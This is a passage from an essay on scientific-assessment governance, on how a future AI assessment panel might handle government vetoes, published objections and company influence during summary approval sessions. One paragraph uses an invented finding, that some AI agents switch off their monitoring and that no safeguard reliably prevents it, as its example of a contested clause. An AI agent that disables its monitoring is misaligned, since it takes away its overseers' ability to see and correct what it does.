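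The 2014 assessment got an official summary, but without some of the figures and most of a section. GEO-7 kept its findings but lost its summary, the document busy officials were most likely to read. GEO-7's outcome is probably better for an assessment whose main asset is its credibility, but both were avoidable. The rules could have let the authors publish their own summary, with a list of the governments that endorsed it and those that did not.

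### A company with a government behind it

A frontier developer could influence a session like these without a vote if a government spoke for it. The government might act on the company's advice, as critics suspected in Madrid. It might also object unprompted, because it wants its own companies to lead the market or because its armed forces use their models. After the biotechnology companies left the agricultural assessment, the US and Canadian governments raised much the same complaints as the companies had.

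A country's delegation could even include a company's staff. Lili Fuhr of the Center for International Environmental Law told a reporter that some countries include representatives of their state-owned oil companies in their delegations to climate meetings. Appointing outsiders can also help countries that lack experts. Saint Kitts and Nevis sent four people to approve the latest synthesis report, and three came from Climate Analytics, a climate research institute. An AI assessment that held approval sessions should publish every delegate's employer.

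In an AI session, a friendly government could accept the 6% figure in the invented finding about agents that switch off their monitoring, and propose adding two words to the other clause: "no current safeguard *used alone* reliably prevents this." Readers would infer that a combination of safeguards works, even if nobody had tested one. The authors should refuse the change if the chapters don't support it. But the government could then oppose the original clause until four in the morning, when deleting it would end the session.

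The outcome depends on what right the government or company has.

| Right | What an objector has to do | What happens when time runs out | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Hold out longer than the others | The clause goes, or the whole summary fails | Usually a text with no sign of the dispute |
| Comment | Persuade the authors | The authors' clause stands | The objection, if the panel publishes comments |
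| Published objection | Put its name to a reason | The authors' clause stands, with the objection beside it | Who disagrees, and why |

An objector with a veto can get its way by delaying, even if its objection is wrong, whereas an objector with either of the other rights gains nothing by delaying and has to produce an argument. A veto does make governments more likely to feel they own the result, but the American statement of 2018 suggests that this benefit is unreliable.

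A published objection works best against an isolated government, as it did in Madrid, where the prospect of a footnote was enough. It puts less pressure on a government that is happy for others to know its position. In Interlaken the United States opposed a figure on climate investment and did not back down, but the session kept the figure in the report and recorded the objection. When dozens of governments disagree, as they did over country groups in 2014, listing them would embarrass nobody, but it would still be better than deleting the disputed material.

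The organizers of an AI report could drop the governments' veto and still hold a meeting of several days in which delegates, and perhaps company engineers, question the authors about every sentence of the summary. Mach and colleagues suggest that report authors responded more fully to governments' concerns when they met in person than when they read written comments. After the meeting, the authors alone would decide on the wording, and each government would have two weeks to endorse the summary, decline or submit an objection of up to 200 words. The panel would publish on a date set in advance, whether or not every government had replied.
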